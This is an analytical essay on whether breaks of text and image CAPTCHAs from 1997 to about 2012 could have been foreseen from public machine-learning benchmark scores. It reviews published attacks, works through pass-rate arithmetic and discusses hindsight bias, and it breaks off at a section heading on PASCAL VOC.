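# Were CAPTCHA breaks foreseeable from public machine-learning benchmarks?

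## What a CAPTCHA assumes about machines, and what foreseeing its fall would mean

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer generates and grades, that most people pass, and that its designers expect current programs to fail. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". It refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a human judge question a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to work out which is which. In a CAPTCHA, a program does the judging. Websites use these tests to stop scripts from, for example, opening thousands of free email accounts or voting thousands of times in an online poll.

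Programs have learned to pass one kind of CAPTCHA after another, starting with distorted text, then spoken digits, photographs of street objects and small interactive puzzles. Over the same years, machine-learning researchers published scores on public benchmarks that tested very similar abilities. Whether someone following those scores could have foreseen the breaks depends on what a CAPTCHA assumes about machines and what counts as foreseeing its failure.

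### A distorted word and a benchmark

Yahoo's CAPTCHA of the early 2000s is a good example, described by Baird and Popat (2002) in *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*. A program picked an English word at random, set it in a randomly chosen typeface, and then made it harder to read by bending the word, degrading the print or drawing white lines through it. The visitor had to type the word. The program could grade the answer without reading the image, because it had chosen the word itself.

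A benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed scoring method that research groups use to compare their systems. MNIST, a classic benchmark, consists of images of single handwritten digits. A group trains its program on some of the images, tests it on others it has not seen, and publishes the share it gets wrong. In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) used a character reader against several commercial CAPTCHAs ("human interaction proof" is an older name for a CAPTCHA). The reader had an error rate of 0.4% on MNIST.

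Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to whether a CAPTCHA can be broken, even though benchmarks and CAPTCHAs both consist of images with known answers. A benchmark stays fixed while people improve on it, but the operator of a CAPTCHA can change the test overnight. Benchmark scores also usually count single items, whereas a CAPTCHA visitor has to get the whole challenge right. Spammers who beat a CAPTCHA, unlike people who do well on a benchmark, don't want everyone to know.

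### What "hard" meant in 2003

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford formally defined the idea. They took their method from cryptography, where designers openly state which problem an attacker would have to solve, such as factoring a 1024-bit number, and argue that nobody can currently solve it. They replaced the factoring problem with an AI problem.

*CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* defines an AI problem as a set of questions, a rule for how often each comes up, and a correct answer to each. A program solves the problem at level (δ, τ) if it answers at least a fraction δ of the questions correctly, taking no longer than τ on any of them. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program does this and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people pass it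 more than a fraction β of the time, and if any program that passes it more than a fraction η of the time could be used to solve a hard AI problem. Distorted-word tests meet this last condition almost automatically, because a program that passes them can read distorted words, which was an open problem in machine vision.

The attacker in this scheme knows everything about the test, including its code, except the random choices made for each visitor. The test must not depend on a secret database. The scheme assumes that the attacker's algorithms are not much better than the published state of the art.

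"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" points out that no one can prove machines cannot read distorted words, since the human brain is itself, on a mechanistic view, a program that can. A CAPTCHA relies instead on two claims about the research community at a given moment, that nobody has a program that passes the test and that experts think writing one is hard. Either claim can become false without any change to the test. A site that relied on a CAPTCHA in 2003 was therefore relying on a claim about public progress in AI, which a reader of the right journals could check.

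The paper did not treat the claim as permanent, remarking that many people in the AI community agree that researchers will eventually solve all hard AI problems. It presented this as acceptable, partly because a CAPTCHA only has to hold while the visitor is answering it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. When one problem was solved, designers could switch to another, and the field would have gained a useful piece of AI. This plan requires somebody to notice that the problem has been solved. The assumption about attackers does not help with that, because a spammer whose program reads better than the published ones has every reason to keep quiet.

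Some ways of getting past a CAPTCHA don't depend on AI progress, so no machine-learning benchmark could have predicted them. Caine and Hengartner argued in *The AI Hardness of CAPTCHAs does not imply Robust Network Security* that a hard AI problem is necessary for security but not sufficient, since a site can build a sound test into a faulty protocol. Attackers also pay people to solve the challenges, as Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) noted in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*.

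More recently, *When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) questioned the premise that machines have to be worse than people. Its audio CAPTCHAs use sounds that people reliably mishear, such as a tone that seems to rise when it has no overall trend, and accept the misheard answer as correct, so a program that measures the sound accurately fails. Across seven audio models and eight ways of prompting them, the best pass rates were 19% on one test and 17% on the other, against 78% and 90% for people. This departs only partly from the 2003 scheme, because the tests still depend on current programs being bad at predicting what a human listener will report. The experiments also did not include models trained on labelled examples of the task.

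### From one letter to a whole word

Suppose a program gets each character right with probability a (its item accuracy), and that its success on one character has no bearing on its success on the next. Its pass rate on a challenge of n characters is then a multiplied by itself n times, or aⁿ. For six characters:

| Item accuracy | Pass rate on six characters |
|---|---|
| 22% | 0.01% |
| 46% | 1% |
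| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

Researchers disagree over which pass rate makes a CAPTCHA broken, but many of the proposed rates are low. Chellapilla and colleagues wanted people to pass about 90% of the time and scripts to pass no more than once in 10,000 tries (0.01%), because a script loses almost nothing by failing. If an operator can tolerate a pass rate of at most 1%, a program that misreads more than half of all characters can already do damage, though it would look hopeless on a benchmark. The steep change in the middle of the table is also one reason breaks looked sudden.

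Real CAPTCHAs bend this formula, and Chellapilla and colleagues' figures show how much. They separated segmentation, which means finding where each character lies in the image, from recognition, which means naming the character once found. The pass rate is then the segmentation rate times aⁿ. For the CAPTCHA of Mailblocks, an email service, that gave 0.888 × 0.959⁷, or 66.2%. For Google's, where the letters often touched, it gave 0.102 × 0.893^6.5, or 4.9% (6.5 being the average length). Their reader was not much worse on Google's letters than on Mailblocks'. From recognition alone, aⁿ would have predicted a pass rate of about 48% on Google's test, ten times too high. Segmentation succeeds or fails for the whole image at once, and MNIST, with its one digit per image, does not measure it. (Both totals are products of measured rates and not counts of solved challenges, so they take independence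 between the characters for granted.)

Other departures raise the pass rate. Yahoo's early CAPTCHA used a dictionary of only about 561 words, so a program that guessed blindly would be right about 0.18% of the time, eighteen times Chellapilla and colleagues' limit. A program that recognizes three letters of a dictionary word can often infer the rest.

Uneven difficulty has the same effect and is easier to miss. If half the challenges are lightly distorted and a program reads 90% of their characters, while the other half are badly distorted and it reads 10%, its average item accuracy is 50%. The table gives a pass rate of 1.6% for that accuracy, but the actual pass rate is about 27%, nearly all of it from the easy half. So aⁿ is a rough way to convert item accuracy to pass rate. It can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and anyone using it has to consider what the benchmark left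 out.

### Asking more than once

A cryptographer who fears that attackers can factor 1024-bit numbers can move to 2048 bits. AI problems have no comparable size to increase, so von Ahn and colleagues proposed repeating the test instead. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its rate to 1%. They showed that if people pass more often than programs by any margin, repetition can widen the gap until people almost always pass and programs almost always fail, provided the test runs for enough rounds and allows a few mistakes. The number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the original gap, so a gap half as large needs roughly four times as many rounds.

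Adding rounds to a test also makes more work for people. Suppose a person passes each round 90% of the time and a program passes 50% of the time. The shortest test that the person passes with at least 99% probability and the program with at most 1% has 25 rounds, of which the visitor must pass at least 19. In *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which compares its own system with Google's widely used reCAPTCHA, 30 people took an average of 13.3 seconds per reCAPTCHA challenge. At that speed, 25 rounds take about five and a half minutes.

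Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that CAPTCHAs which take people a long time are probably useless in practice. The same 30 people succeeded in 82.5% of their reCAPTCHA attempts, and if their failures were independent, requiring two passes in a row would let through only 68%. Later measurements also suggest that people have very little patience for CAPTCHAs. In *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a field study of reCAPTCHA, 40% of participants found the image version annoying, against fewer than 10% for the checkbox. Searles and colleagues offered people money to take part in a study, and between 18% and 45% of them, depending on the pay and the set-up, left after seeing the first CAPTCHA. Shop customers, who are not paid, may well be less patient.

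Repeated tests can still help separate people from programs. When Bao and colleagues required a pass on both of their audio tests, the best program's pass rate fell to 3%, while 76% of people still passed. The median time for the pair was 81.7 seconds. But once a program passes as often as people do, each extra round lowers both pass rates equally.

### What would count as foreseeing a break

Four questions distinguish CAPTCHA breaks that people could have foreseen from those that only seem foreseeable in hindsight. They apply equally to CAPTCHAs based on distorted text, audio and image grids.

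1. Did a public benchmark measure the needed ability before the break? Naming single digits is only part of that ability if the letters in the CAPTCHA touch each other.
2. Did the best score on that benchmark imply a damaging pass rate? This means converting item accuracy into a pass rate and allowing for segmentation, small dictionaries and uneven difficulty.
3. Did anyone say so in advance, and when? The score may have been public for years before somebody drew the conclusion in print.
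4. Was the date predictable, or only the direction?

A break is foreseeable in direction if public evidence showed that a type of CAPTCHA would fall, without showing when. It is foreseeable in date if the evidence allowed a forecast of roughly when. The remark that every hard AI problem will be solved eventually is a very safe forecast of direction. In 2002, Baird and Popat asked how long a distorted-text test could resist a serious attack, and judged from the history of machine reading that the gap between people and machines was wide and "only slowly narrowing". Their judgment gives a direction and a speed but no date, so it would have been little help to an operator deciding whether to replace a test this year or in five years. Forecasting the date would require several years of benchmark scores, the pass rate at which the operator would abandon the test, and some reason to believe that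 the benchmark's images are about as hard as the CAPTCHA's.

Hindsight makes it easy to answer all four questions too generously. Psychologists use the term hindsight bias for the tendency to see an event as having been more likely than it looked beforehand. Research on it goes back to experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. Attempts to replicate that first demonstration have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The bias itself has wider support. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the field, reports that later studies found it in clinical diagnosis, patent evaluation and safety engineering, among other areas. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how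 things looked at the time might.

Courts in many countries have a similar rule and may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted (Roese and Vohs, 2012). For CAPTCHAs, that means counting only the scores and statements that were public before the break, and reading them as a careful person would have then. In 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues had a character reader with a 0.4% error rate on MNIST, but they could find the letters in only one in ten Google CAPTCHAs. Their success at finding letters largely determined their pass rate, and nobody could have worked it out from MNIST. Someone looking back from 2026 could overlook this and take the 0.4% as clear notice that distorted text was no longer secure.

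## 1997 to 2008: handwritten digits and the first distorted-text CAPTCHAs

In 1997, scripts were submitting web addresses in bulk to the search engine AltaVista to push certain pages up its rankings. A team at DEC, the computer company behind AltaVista, responded by requiring anyone adding a page to type out random text from a picture that mixed typefaces. Chellapilla and colleagues count this as the first CAPTCHA. According to *The Surprising Secrets Behind Those CAPTCHA Images*, the team looked up how to make a page readable by software in its office scanner's manual, then did the opposite. Andrei Broder, AltaVista's chief scientist, said in January 2002 that the filter had cut spam submissions by more than 95%.

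*Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) describes a similar problem at Yahoo, where pornography companies and others were using scripts to open thousands of free email accounts every minute and send junk mail from them. Manuel Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon University had designed a test called Gimpy, which overlays ten dictionary words in pairs on a cluttered background and requires the visitor to type any three. Yahoo's distorted-word test was an easier version called EZ-Gimpy.

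Text quickly became the usual material for CAPTCHAs. The first reason Chellapilla and colleagues give is that machine reading "is a well studied field and the state of the art is well known". Designers nevertheless chose distortions to defeat commercial reading programs, such as ScanSoft's, which were a poor guide to what researchers could do.

### Why commercial readers failed and trainable ones did not

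In 1998 the best programs already misread fewer than one in a hundred MNIST digits. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, built the dataset from 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. A program that adds up weighted pixels misread 12% of the test digits, and one that looks for the most similar stored examples misread 5%. LeNet-5, a convolutional neural network (a program that learns small visual patterns from labelled examples and looks for them all over the image), misread 0.95%. When LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 shifted, stretched and slanted copies to its training images, the error fell to 0.8%, or 82 digits, some of which were ambiguous to people. Three slightly smaller networks working together reached 0.7%. Banks in the United States were already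 using a commercial system built around LeNet-5 to read millions of checks.

After that the error fell slowly, because little was left to remove. Belongie, Malik and Puzicha (2000) reported 0.63% in *Shape Context*, using a quite different method. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) reached 0.4%, the best result they knew of, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*.

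Simard and colleagues owed much of their record to extra training images made by distorting digits. They gave every pixel a small random shift and smoothed the shifts so that neighboring pixels moved together. These elastic distortions bent and stretched the digits as an unsteady hand might. Distorting a digit is easy and working out how it was distorted is hard, but a network trained on many distorted copies learns to recognize the digit anyway. Their convolutional network had an error rate of 0.6% with ordinary shifts, rotations and stretches, and 0.4% with elastic distortions.

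CAPTCHA designers also warped their letters, to defeat programs that compare a letter with a stored template. To imitate the warping in commercial CAPTCHAs, Chellapilla and colleagues used almost the same method, a field of random shifts followed by a smoothing filter. One of the main defenses of distorted text therefore closely resembled the distortions used to train the best digit reader.

In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition in Reading based Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) attributed the failure of commercial readers to their design for clean, high-quality scans. The products broke down quickly when letters were warped or had lines running through them. Outdated methods cannot explain the failure, since LeCun and colleagues noted in 1998 that a large share of commercial readers already contained neural networks. A trainable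 recognizer can learn from examples of the distortion itself, and a CAPTCHA is an unusually good source of these because it has to produce new ones for every visitor.

A test that defeated every reading program on the market had therefore shown only that nobody was selling a program trained on that test.

### From digit matching to Yahoo's words

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, computer vision researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a method that had first succeeded on the MNIST digits. Malik, Belongie and Puzicha had reported a 0.63% error rate with it in 2000, which *Shape Context* described as lower than any other published result. The method describes each point on a shape's outline by where the rest of the outline lies around it, then bends one shape toward another and measures how well the descriptions match.

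According to *Up to the Challenge*, an article in SIAM News, carefully comparing an image with every word in a dictionary would have been far too slow. Mori and Malik added a quick first pass that discarded nearly all candidates, and used the slow matching only on the rest. They tested two versions on 191 EZ-Gimpy images that they had not used for tuning. The version that looked for letters and then assembled them into words got 158 right (83%), and the version that matched whole words got 176 right (92%).

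They had only 24 images of the harder Gimpy. Their program named at least one correct word in 92% of them, at least two in 75%, and all three in 33% (8 images). With so few images, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 53%, though even 18% is far more than a site could tolerate. On average the program got about two-thirds of the words right, for which the formula aⁿ predicts a pass rate of about 30%.

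Mori and Malik concluded that Yahoo could no longer use EZ-Gimpy to keep scripts out. Their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, lists press coverage from November and December 2002. Yahoo introduced a second version of its test in August 2004, about twenty months after that coverage. Also in 2004, another group raised the pass rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99%.

The first news of the break came two years after the MNIST score, and the two results shared an author. Few outsiders would have connected them. In 2002, Baird and Popat still thought the gap between human and machine reading was closing only slowly. Mori and Malik counted LeCun's convolutional networks among the most plausible alternatives to their own method, but thought it "not obvious" that these networks could cope with clutter designed to confuse programs.

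### Six schemes and one network

Chellapilla and Simard (2004), in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, settled that doubt for most of the commercial tests then in use. Simard was the first author of the paper with the MNIST record, and the pair, both at Microsoft, reused its network design. For each scheme, they labelled 2,500 challenges by hand, wrote a separate program to find the characters, and trained the network to identify them. The network design stayed the same across schemes and didn't need cleaned-up images.

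The table gives their measurements. The last column is a calculation from their figures: the pass rate if the program had found every character.

| Scheme | Challenges with all characters found | Characters named correctly | Pass rate | Pass rate with perfect segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% | 75% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% | 50% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% | 78% |
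| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% | 61% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% | 30% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% | 48% |

The program's success rate on even the two strongest schemes was almost 500 times the 0.01% limit, which Chellapilla and Simard derived by dividing the cost of one automated attempt by the cost of paying a person to do the job. The program did not use the dictionary behind EZ-Gimpy, which explains why it did worse there than Mori and Malik's. Yahoo's new test had no dictionary, and within months of its launch the program could still solve it in nearly half of its attempts.

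Segmentation accounted for most of the difference among the six schemes. Accuracy at recognizing characters varied only from 82% to 96%, while the success rate at finding them varied from 10% to 95%. Chellapilla and Simard reported that most errors came from segmentation, even though most of their programming effort had gone into it. They concluded that making segmentation hard was the best way to confuse a learning program, and Microsoft deployed a test built on that idea for Hotmail registrations.

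### People against the network

The Microsoft group next asked whether single distorted letters could still distinguish people from programs. In an early comparison, 76 volunteers read strings of eight characters, so they had to find the letters as well as name them, while the network received each letter separately. The experiment in *Computers beat Humans* removed that difference.

Chellapilla and colleagues ran seven experiments, one for each type of distortion. For each, they generated 110,000 random characters, using 90,000 to train the network, 10,000 to check its progress and 10,000 to test it. The characters were capital letters and digits in Times Roman, excluding five that are easy to confuse (I, O, Q, 0 and 1), and each was shifted, resized and tilted at random. The researchers then increased each distortion well past what any real website would use.

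The human participants were 44 employees of a large software company, all with normal or corrected eyesight, who were entered in a raffle for an Xbox. They saw one character per box, ten for each setting, drawn from the same kind of images used to test the network. They took 19 seconds on average for ten characters.

| Distortion | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine ripples along the strokes ("local warp") | Very accurate up to level 40, poor from level 60 | Above 99.5% up to level 60, above 96% at level 80 |
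| Bending of the whole letter ("global warp") | Above 85% at every level | Above 85%, marginally better than people |
| Thin arcs across the letter | Accurate up to a density of 1.5, then a quick fall | Above 95% throughout |
| Thick arcs across the letter | Rapid fall | Large fall, but clearly ahead of people |
| Thick arcs that avoid the letter | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Thin arcs in the background color, which cut into the letter | Near 100% | Near 100% |
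| Thick arcs in the background color | Slight drop above a density of 1.5 | Almost no change |

(Density measures how many arcs the image has for its size. It ran from 0.5 to 2.5.)

The network did at least as well as people in all seven experiments, and its lead tended to grow as the distortion increased. The most striking case was fine ripples, where a designer who raised the distortion to the strengths at which people began to fail would have blocked customers while letting scripts through. Only thick arcs across the letter seriously reduced the network's accuracy, because they erased much of the letter, and they reduced people's accuracy more.

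The comparison is still not quite fair. The network had trained on 90,000 examples of each distortion, while the volunteers had no practice. The test also used only one typeface, and office workers at a software company probably read screens better than the average Yahoo customer. But the network's extra practice should count when judging a CAPTCHA, because an attacker can train a program on a site's own images and the site can't train its visitors.

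Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that designers could no longer count on character recognition to add much strength, and that the next generation of tests would have to rely on segmentation. In their other 2005 paper, they called segmentation-based tests "the future" and predicted that the range of difficulty that suits people and stops programs would shrink as computer vision improved, since people were unlikely to get better at reading distorted text. They gave no dates for either prediction.

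### The forecast meets an attack

The first half of the forecast described something that had already happened. The second half, that segmentation would remain hard for computers, could still turn out wrong, and Microsoft's own test was the obvious place to check. It showed eight capital letters and digits among random arcs. Some arcs were as thick as the strokes of a letter, so a program looking for letters would mistake some arcs for them.

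Microsoft estimated its CAPTCHA's strength by counting the possible guesses. If a recognizer marks 20 places in the picture as possible letters and only 8 are real, there are 125,970 ways to choose 8 of them. For one sample picture, Chellapilla and colleagues put the odds of guessing the right set between 1 in 12,870 and 1 in about 10.5 million. They acknowledged that they had not built a program that did better than guessing. These odds apply only if an attacker cannot tell the false letters from the real ones.

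They also reported that people found these tests easy, reading more than 91% of characters correctly on one design and more than 89% on a denser one. If errors were independent, people with 91% accuracy per character would get all eight right only about 47% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in the worst pictures, so the true figure should be higher, but it could still be well short of the 90% the designers wanted.

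In the summer of 2007, Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad of Newcastle University collected 600 of Microsoft's challenges, using 100 to develop an attack and 500 to test it. *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (Yan and Salah El Ahmad, 2008) reports that their program located all eight characters, in order, in 92% of the test challenges, taking about a twelfth of a second for each. The program used simple rules rather than machine learning. The rules exploited regularities in the design, such as the fixed number of characters and the way the arcs tended to differ from letters in size, shape and position.

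Yan and Salah El Ahmad estimated the pass rate without recognizing the characters. They took a 95% recognition rate from the Microsoft group's own experiments and calculated 0.92 × 0.95⁸, or about 61%. Microsoft had aimed to limit automated attacks to 0.01%. Actual results might have differed somewhat, but Yan and Salah El Ahmad thought their estimate was conservative because the deployed letters were much less distorted than those in the Microsoft experiments.

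The Newcastle researchers told Microsoft about their attack in September 2007 and, at its request, kept it secret until April 10, 2008. Until then, a reader of the open literature would have believed the test was sound. PWNtcha, a website that rated CAPTCHAs, described the test in January 2008 as very good and difficult to break. In February 2008, the security firm Websense analyzed a script that was opening Windows Live accounts with a success rate of 30% to 35%. A remote server supplied the answers, so it is unclear whether a program or low-paid workers were solving the tests.

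A variant of the attack found the characters in about 77% of challenges from a test that Yahoo used until March 2008, for an estimated pass rate of 60%. The estimated pass rate on Yahoo's replacement test was 26%. Google's test held up best. Yan and Salah El Ahmad split only 12 of 100 of its challenges correctly, which implies a pass rate of 8.7%. Google appears to have fixed that weakness by the time they published.

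Google packed its letters tightly together instead of adding arcs, and Yan and Salah El Ahmad thought this the most promising defense. They wrote that their results did not overturn the principle of making segmentation hard. The half of the 2005 forecast that named segmentation as the remaining defense therefore held up, although Microsoft's version was broken. Packing letters together also makes them harder for people to read. When "r" and "n" touch they look like "m", and the researchers found such ambiguities in about 6% of Google's challenges and 10% of Yahoo's new ones.

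### Direction and date

Before most of these tests existed, benchmark results already suggested that programs could read single characters well enough to break them. A six-character test stays within Chellapilla and Simard's limit only if a program reads fewer than 22% of the characters correctly. In 1998 the best published networks read more than 99% of MNIST digits correctly. Distorted letters are harder to read than handwritten digits, and there are more of them to tell apart, but a network would have had to lose more than three quarters of its accuracy for the test to stay within the limit.

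Anyone could have made that argument in 1998, but it would have been reasonable to doubt it. MNIST digits sit alone on a blank background, and as late as 2003 Mori and Malik, who knew the field well, were unsure how well neural networks would handle clutter. Training was also slow. Simard and colleagues put the hardware of 2003 at about 30 times the speed of hardware from eight years earlier. The benchmark therefore supports a forecast of the direction of progress, though with some doubt.

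A CAPTCHA operator could have found out what a network could do at the time by training one on a few thousand labelled examples. Chellapilla and Simard needed only 1,600 training challenges per scheme, and they published their results a year after the MNIST record. Running that experiment did not require predicting progress in machine learning or the date of a break, but someone did have to think of trying it on a CAPTCHA.

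The pass rates were harder to predict because they depended mostly on segmentation, or separating the characters. LeCun and colleagues had called this one of the hardest problems in handwriting recognition, and in 2004 Chellapilla and Simard were still proposing that researchers build artificial datasets to study it. Without such a benchmark, no one could have used public scores to predict that Microsoft's test would be broken in 2007. Microsoft's designers had expected their tests to weaken over time, and a team with good intuitions about security then found the weakness in one summer.

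Yan and Salah El Ahmad doubted that a single segmentation attack would ever work on all text CAPTCHAs, because hundreds of designs were in use. They expected attackers to need a range of methods instead. But LeCun and colleagues had already shown in 1998 that one network, swept across an image, could read overlapping digits without first separating them, though it had not yet beaten the standard method.

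## 2007 to 2014: cats, dogs and image-classification benchmarks

In the summer of 2007, while Yan and Salah El Ahmad were working on Microsoft's distorted-text test, another group at the company was already offering a CAPTCHA without text. The group called it Asirra, for "Animal Species Image Recognition for Restricting Access", and Microsoft (2007) had described it on a company blog that May. Visitors saw 12 photographs of cats and dogs and had to select every cat.

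A photo test needs a huge stock of pictures whose correct answers the site knows and an attacker does not. *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* (Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez, 2009) describes earlier photo tests that lacked one. KittenAuth, which asked visitors to find kittens, had fewer than 100 pictures, so an attacker could label them all by hand. Another test took its labels from Google Image Search, and these could be wrong because a search for "bicycle" could return pictures of a band of that name.

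*Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) describes a CAPTCHA built from three million photos supplied by its partner Petfinder.com, a website that finds homes for shelter animals. Shelter volunteers had already sorted the photos into cats and dogs, and Asirra put an "adopt me" link under each one. Asirra depended on a secret database, which the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA had ruled out. But people liked it, and in user studies they passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds.

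### A ceiling of 60%

Asirra's designers needed to know how often a program could label a photo correctly. A program that guesses blindly passes one challenge in 4,096 (0.024%), already more than twice the 0.01% limit that Chellapilla and Simard had set. Any skill at telling cats from dogs raises the pass rate steeply, since the pass rate is the accuracy on one photo raised to the 12th power. That formula could be wrong by a factor of ten for distorted text, but it is close to exact for Asirra, because a program has no letters to find first and the site draws each photo separately, so hard photos don't cluster in the same challenge.

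Elson and colleagues first built a program that used color histograms, which record how much of each color a picture contains. It labelled 56.9% of the photos correctly. They also surveyed the research literature and asked vision experts at Microsoft Research, and concluded that an accuracy above 60% would be "difficult without a significant advance in the state of the art".

The designers of this CAPTCHA also consulted published benchmark scores, as an operator following public progress in AI is supposed to do. They cited PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest begun in 2005 in which programs identified everyday objects in photographs. In the 2006 contest, programs could tell cats and dogs from things like bicycles, but often confused the two animals with each other.

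Asirra's designers forecast that programs would label at most 60% of photos correctly, which left little room for error. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021) gives 0.6% as the highest automated pass rate the designers would tolerate. A program reaches that rate when it labels about 65% of photos correctly. At 70% accuracy, the pass rate would be 1.4%, and at 80% it would be 6.9%.

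### Where 1 in 54,000 came from

In their abstract, the part most readers would have seen, Elson and colleagues put a program's chance of solving Asirra at no better than 1 in 54,000, "barring a major advance in machine vision". But they also estimated that a machine-vision attack would succeed 0.2% of the time, or about 1 in 500.

The 0.2% is 0.6 to the 12th power, or 1 in 459. The 1 in 54,000 probably describes the same 60% program facing a second defense, the "token bucket". Elson, Howell and Douceur (2009) explain this rule in *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets*, a patent application they filed in September 2007. In their example, each internet address starts with 100 tokens. Every answer uses one token, and every correct answer adds five. Once the tokens run out, the site treats a correct answer as wrong but still adds the five tokens.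 The visitor must then get another challenge right within the next five tries.

A program that solves a single challenge with probability p has a long-run pass rate of 5p² under this rule. A blind guesser would pass about once in 3.4 million attempts, the figure in the patent application. The 60% program would pass about once in 42,000 attempts. With four tokens per correct answer instead of five, it would pass about once in 53,000, which is very near the published number. People hardly notice the rule, because someone who solves 99 challenges in 100 would fail to get a second one right within five tries only once in 10 billion.

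The rule squares whatever success rate the program already has, so it squares any error in the forecast too. It also stops working once a program solves more than one challenge in five, because the program then gains tokens faster than it uses them. The inventors expected to need such measures, and wrote that programs would get better at classifying these photos as machine vision improved. Their 60% ceiling was a claim about how fast that would happen.

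### Five months

The designers presented their paper in October 2007, and the ceiling lasted until March 24, 2008, when the Cryptology ePrint Archive received Golle (2008), *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*. The paper describes a program that labelled 82.7% of Asirra's photos correctly. At that accuracy it would solve 10.3% of challenges, about 50 times the designers' figure of 0.2%.

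Philippe Golle, of the Palo Alto Research Center, collected 13,000 photos from Asirra's website and sorted them by hand. His program divided each picture into a grid of cells and measured color and texture. To measure texture, it recorded how closely the picture matched each of a set of five-by-five-pixel tiles. He trained a support-vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples, on 8,000 photos. It classified 77.1% of pictures correctly using color alone, 80.4% using texture alone and 82.7% using both.

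The designers' own program had also used color, but scored only 56.9%. The main difference in the color features was that Golle's program recorded whether a color appeared anywhere in a cell, while the designers' recorded how much of it there was. Golle's explanation was that an animal's size in the picture changes the amount of each color but not which colors are present. The designers had tested one simple program and taken its score as a sign of what programs in general could do.

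It is debatable whether this was the "significant advance" that the designers had allowed for. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues called Golle's approach "rather conventional" but credited it with advancing the state of the art in telling cats from dogs. The support-vector machines it used dated from 1995, and free software for training them had been available since 2001. But before Golle, nobody had published a serious attempt on this task, so nobody knew how well ordinary methods would do.

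Asirra exposes a weakness in the 2003 definition of a hard AI problem, which requires AI researchers to agree that a program is hard to find. It came close to meeting this condition, since its designers had asked experts, who agreed that telling cats from dogs was hard. Cryptographers trust that factoring is hard because many people have tried to factor large numbers and failed. The experts' view did not rest on a comparable record of failed attempts.

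Hernandez-Castro and colleagues then showed that a program could score near 60% without examining what the photos showed. Asirra's designers had released about 25,000 labelled photos so that researchers could test the system, and the group looked only at statistical properties of the image files. A rule based on file size alone was right 57.8% of the time, because the dog photos tended to be larger files. This matched the accuracy of the designers' color program. It was still below the 60% ceiling and would solve only about 0.14% of challenges, so it would not have broken Asirra on its own. But it suggests that a ceiling only a few points higher was risky to rely on.

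Sources differ on Golle's pass rate. Golle reports 10.3%, but Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, whose own attack came in 2012, give it as 9.2%. Golle's figure is the right one, because an accuracy of 82.7% on each of 12 images gives a pass rate of 10.2%, which is within rounding of 10.3%. A pass rate of 9.2% would require an accuracy of only 82.0%, so that figure is probably a slip. Another version of Golle's abstract reports an accuracy of 80.6% and a pass rate of 7.5%, which agree with each other and seem to describe a weaker version of the program.

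### Why Asirra survived its first break

In the first version of his paper, Golle wrote that with suitable safeguards Asirra offered "an appealing balance between usability and security", and he did not call for its removal. He advised against the designers' proposal for partial credit, which would give visitors some credit for a nearly correct answer. A program that classifies 82.7% of photos correctly gets all 12 right in about 10% of challenges and exactly 11 right in another 26%, so forgiving a single mistake would help it considerably.

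Golle rated the token bucket more highly. With five tokens per correct answer, the rule would cut the program's long-run pass rate from 10.3% to about 5.3%. Even if the site required two correct answers in a row, the rate would be about 1.1%, nearly double the rate the designers had said they would tolerate. A program also faces no penalty until it has used up an address's first 100 tokens, which matters when attackers control many addresses.

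The designers could instead have shown more photos. Each challenge would have needed 27 to hold Golle's program to a 0.6% success rate, and users working at the same pace per photo would have taken a little over a minute to solve it.

Websites kept using the 12-photo version. In April 2012, four years after the attack, the technology writer Ed Bott recommended Asirra to readers tired of illegible text in *finally a captcha that works for humans* (2012). He complained about a Ticketmaster CAPTCHA that was hard to make out, though easier than many others. Website operators still had a reasonable case for choosing Asirra over distorted text, since programs were also reading distorted text and people found the photos much easier.

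### What PASCAL VOC measured

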